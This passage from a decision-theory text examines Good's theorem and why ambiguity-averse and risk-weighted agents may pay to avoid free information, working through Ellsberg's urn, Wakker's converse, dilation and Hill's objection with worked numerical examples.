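The agent does have a weakness, because money above the threshold is worth nothing to it. Suppose a win paid 40 instead of 20. The threshold of 30 would still be among the best, but after a win the agent could reach a total of 50. It would then be indifferent to giving a trader 20 of this for nothing. The plan's CVaR would still be 15, so the original objective gives no reason to refuse either. The agent can protect itself by choosing the option with the higher mean whenever two are tied.

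## Paying to avoid free information

A sophisticated agent that foresees how news will change its choice may pay a trader to let it decide before the news arrives, just as it may pay to remove one of its own options. This seems especially odd because the agent could apparently ignore any information that did not help it.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and then picks the best act. Suppose the agent can choose an act a now, or first learn which of several answers e₁, e₂, … is true. The two options are worth

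choosing now: max over a of Σ_k p(e_k) · E[u(a) | e_k],

learning first: Σ_k p(e_k) · max over a of E[u(a) | e_k].

The two expressions differ only in the order of the sum and the maximum. An agent that chooses now must use the same act whatever the answer, while an informed agent can pick the best act for each answer. Learning is therefore at least as good as choosing now, and strictly better unless one act is best after every answer.

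*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) gives an example with two urns, one holding ten black marbles and the other ten white ones. A fair coin selects an urn, and the agent can bet that a marble drawn from it will be black, winning 3 or losing 1. Betting without knowing the urn has an expected payoff of 1. If the agent first learns which urn the coin selected, it bets only when it is sure to win, and the expected payoff rises to 1.5.

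Good's proof uses linearity in probabilities twice. It assumes that the present value of an act is the average of its values after each answer, and that the value of learning is the average of what the agent will get. Neither step is generally valid for an agent with a weighting function or several priors.

The information must also be free in the sense that learning it changes nothing else about the decision. Bradley and Steele point out that learning who the murderer is before reading a detective novel is not free, because it spoils the book. *The Value of Knowledge*, by Skyrms, adds that the agent must be certain it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Someone who expects to choose the worst act after hearing the news has a good reason not to hear it. A sophisticated agent that refuses information is in a milder version of this position, since it foresees making a choice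 that it would not make now.

Others had the idea before Good. Skyrms found a version in unpublished notes by Frank Ramsey from the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) identifies another in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

### An answer worth paying not to hear

When yellow pays 1 under either bet in Ellsberg's urn, a maxmin agent initially values the bet on black at 2/3 and the bet on red at 1/3, but it switches to red if it learns that the ball is not yellow. A sophisticated agent foresees this switch, so it would pay up to 1/3 not to learn whether the ball is yellow.

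Both bets pay 1 if the ball is yellow, so the agent's choice between them matters only if the ball is not yellow. Learning whether it is yellow therefore has no bearing on which bet is better. An expected-utility agent would neither gain nor lose from learning this, however many black balls it thought the urn held.

Other answers would help the maxmin agent. The table shows what the decision is worth at the start, depending on what the agent will learn before it bets. The last column is for an expected-utility agent that is sure the urn holds 30 black balls.

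| The agent learns | Maxmin agent | Expected-utility agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Whether the ball is yellow | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Whether the ball is red | 1 | 1 |
| The exact colour | 1 | 1 |

The maxmin agent would therefore pay up to 1/3 to learn the exact colour, and up to 1/3 to avoid learning only whether it is yellow.

The first step of Good's proof fails here. Valued by its worst case, the bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3 at the start, 1 after "yellow" and 0 after "not yellow". The urn may contain no yellow balls, so the lowest possible average of the two later values is 0 rather than 2/3.

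### Wakker's converse

*Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* (Wakker, 1988) proves that every agent that violates independence will refuse free information in some problem. Suppose an agent prefers p to q, but prefers a mixture of q and r to the same mixture of p and r. It must choose between the two mixtures and can first learn whether chance has led to r.

1. If it learns that chance has not led to r, it takes p, which it prefers to q. Learning first therefore gives it the mixture containing p.
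2. If it refuses the information, it can choose the mixture containing q.
3. It prefers the second mixture, so it refuses, and would pay something to do so.

In the earlier coin toss, for example, the agent with w(p) = p² plans to gamble if the coin lands tails but would take the sure 4 after seeing tails, so it would pay up to 0.125 to choose without seeing the coin. A CVaR agent with λ = 0.5 would pay up to 1, because it values the plan to gamble at 5 and the plan to take the sure payment at 4, but would take the sure payment after seeing tails.

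Wakker assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and that the agent foresees its later choice. Learning must not change the agent's desires, and can change its beliefs only as the information implies. The argument also uses consequentialism in the first step, and reduction to equate learning with a mixture.

The argument does not assume dynamic consistency. The agent may wish it could commit to q in advance, but it cannot if it accepts the information. Wakker notes that dynamic consistency is more or less equivalent to independence in this setting, so assuming it would have made the argument pointless.

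Given the other assumptions, an agent therefore never refuses free information if and only if it maximises expected utility. Wakker offers this as an argument for independence, but concedes that it may look circular. If someone has a sensible reason to avoid news, such as fear or the effort of absorbing it, Wakker treats that reason as missing from the description of the problem. He suggests that readers who find this unconvincing can read the paper as a proposal for how decision theorists should describe problems.

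Wakker's result does not extend to complete information. According to Schlee's *The Value of Perfect Information in Nonlinear Utility Theory*, perfect information never has negative value for an agent that satisfies a weak dominance axiom. Suppose the coin agent with w(p) = p² could learn the results of both the toss and the gamble before choosing. It would get 10 three quarters of the time and 4 otherwise, which it values at 7.375. Complete information lets the agent get the best available payoff in every case, so no plan made without it can yield a higher payoff. Most real evidence is partial, however, so Wakker's result still applies to it.

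### When every answer makes things less clear

Dilation occurs when every possible answer to a question widens the range of probabilities that an agent gives to some event. Bradley and Steele illustrate it by changing their earlier example. The two urns still hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but the agent does not know how the colours are divided between them.

Before the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the probability of black is exactly 1/2. Any shortage of black marbles in one urn means an equal surplus in the other, and the coin makes both urns equally likely. Once the agent learns which urn it is, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and this is true of either urn. The four-colour urn that Ceron and Vergopoulos describe works the same way. Ellsberg's urn does not quite fit the definition, because learning that the colour is yellow settles every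 bet.

The bet on black still wins 3 or loses 1, so it is worth 1 before the agent hears the answer. After either answer, a maxmin agent allows for an urn with no black marbles and declines the bet. Hearing the answer therefore leaves the agent with 0, so it would pay up to 1 to avoid hearing it.

Yet Good's theorem applies to each of the agent's priors, so no single prior would lead it to refuse free information. Bradley and Steele explain the refusal by comparing the agent to a committee. One member is sure that all the black marbles are in the first urn, and another is sure that they are all in the second. Each would welcome the information if they could decide alone whether to bet. But they know that after either answer the committee will disagree about the bet and its cautious rule will make it decline, so both vote to bet without finding out.

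### Is refusing irrational?

Al-Najjar and Weinstein argue in *The ambiguity aversion literature* that economists who accept Ellsberg's choices as rational must also accept as rational some behaviour that most of them would consider absurd. Their examples are aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs.

Siniscalchi replies in a published comment, *Two out of three ain't bad*, that such behaviour results from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. In Ellsberg's urn, the agent gains nothing by learning whether the ball is yellow, while choosing in advance guarantees that it will bet on black. If the agent can't rely on its later self, it makes sense to pay for that guarantee. This explains why the agent refuses free information. But the agent needs the guarantee only because its own preferences will change, so critics can still call those preferences irrational.

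Buchak's risk-weighted agents face a similar charge. *Externalism and value of information* lists her 2010 work among the attempts to find out what happens to Good's result under weaker assumptions. One possible defence of these agents is that partial evidence can mislead them. Suppose a venture pays 10 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while a safe alternative pays 5. A free report on the venture could turn out as follows:

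| | Venture would succeed | Venture would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable report | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Unfavourable report | 0.10 | 0.05 |

With w(p) = p², investing without the report is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1. After an unfavourable report, the venture still succeeds two times out of three, but the agent values it at only about 4.4 and takes the safe 5. Reading the report first is therefore worth

0.95² × 5 + 0.80² × 5 = 7.71,

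and the agent would pay up to about 0.39 not to read it.

The report could mislead the agent into rejecting a good venture. This risk alone does not justify refusing the report, since the agent could read it and invest anyway. The agent refuses because it knows that, after reading a misleading report, its preferences would have changed and it would no longer choose to invest.

Bradley and Steele respond with a different decision rule, under which the agent rejects an option only if another is better under every prior, and may choose any option that remains. In the dilation example, the agent may therefore accept or decline the bet once it knows the urn. For each prior, the rule permits the later choices that are best under that prior, and by Good's theorem those choices make learning at least as good as not learning. So the rule never requires the agent to refuse free information, although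 it allows the agent to do so.

They argue that no plausible rule for agents with several priors can do better, and that no one should demand more. But the rule also lets the agent pay a lot to refuse information. Suppose all the black marbles are in the first urn, and the agent later makes the wrong choice whichever urn it hears about. Learning is then worth −0.5 on average, while betting without learning is worth 1, so the rule allows the agent to pay up to 1.5 to avoid learning, which is more than the bet is worth. The rule never requires the agent to refuse information, but it gives less guidance than maxmin does.

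### Hill's objection to the calculation

Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, denies that ambiguity-averse agents must refuse information that is really free. He argues that dynamic consistency concerns only the contingencies an agent plans for. An agent that prefers black in Ellsberg's urn may think that it could learn whether the ball is yellow, learn whether it is red, or learn nothing. In that case, its ranking at the start need not match its ranking after learning that the ball is not yellow.

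An agent deciding whether to accept information does know what it is being offered. Hill replies that its priors may then depend on its decision. If it accepts and is dynamically consistent, its set of priors must be rectangular for the information it expects. If it refuses, it can keep a set that produces Ellsberg's choices. Hill says the usual argument wrongly evaluates both options with the second set. He compares the decision to buying property insurance, where the owner should use one probability of damage with the policy and another without it.

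Hill proves that a dynamically consistent maxmin agent welcomes the information in every decision problem exactly when its set of priors after accepting lies within its set after refusing. He illustrates this with an investor whose problem has the same structure as Ellsberg's urn. In terms of the urn, the investor already expects to learn whether the ball is red, and someone also offers to reveal whether it is yellow.

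- If the new information comes on top of the old, the investor will learn the exact colour and accepts.
- If it replaces the old information, the investor may refuse. With Hill's numbers, accepting lowers the value of choosing between red and black from 2/3 to 7/15 when yellow pays 1.

In the second case, Hill says, the information is not free, because it costs the investor other information that it expected to receive.

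This is a good account of cases where one piece of news displaces another, but it is less convincing if the agent expects no other news. To satisfy Hill's condition in Ellsberg's urn, the agent's new set of priors must be rectangular and lie within the old one, where every prior gives red a probability of 1/3. Only a set with a single prior can do both. Just agreeing to hear whether the ball is yellow would therefore force the agent to settle on an exact probability for black. The insurance comparison doesn't support this, because insurance can make an owner more careless, whereas agreeing to hear an answer does not change the urn or provide evidence about it.

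If the agent instead adopts the smallest rectangular set containing its original priors, as in Epstein and Schneider's approach, accepting is worth 1/3 and refusing is still worth 2/3. Hill has shown that a consistent agent can accept the information, but not that it has good reason to hold the beliefs that would lead it to accept.

### Which agents can accept the news

A resolute agent never needs to refuse free information, because it can carry out the same plan whatever it learns. This holds for any criterion, provided the agent is certain to follow its plan. In Ellsberg's urn, the agent learns whether the ball is yellow and still bets on black, as it planned. For the same reason, a CVaR agent that keeps its original threshold has no need to refuse free information.

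The resolute agent avoids one of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaints but not the other. Its bet after learning "not yellow" still depends on what yellow would have paid, which resembles the sensitivity to sunk costs that they consider absurd.

Whether a nested agent refuses free information depends on whether it will still see that information after choosing. In the coin example with w(p) = p², if an agent that chooses in advance sees only its final payoff, it values the plan to gamble at 5.625. Choosing after the toss is worth 5.5, so the agent will pay to choose in advance. If the agent will see the coin before the gamble whether it chooses before or after the toss, the plan to gamble is worth only 4.375. The agent then plans to take the sure 4, and choosing in advance is worth 5.5 too. As long as the stages stay the same, a nested agent never loses by waiting for news before it chooses.

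An agent may still pay to avoid news when it has no decision to make. For example, a nested CVaR agent would rather see only the total of ten coin flips than watch them one by one.
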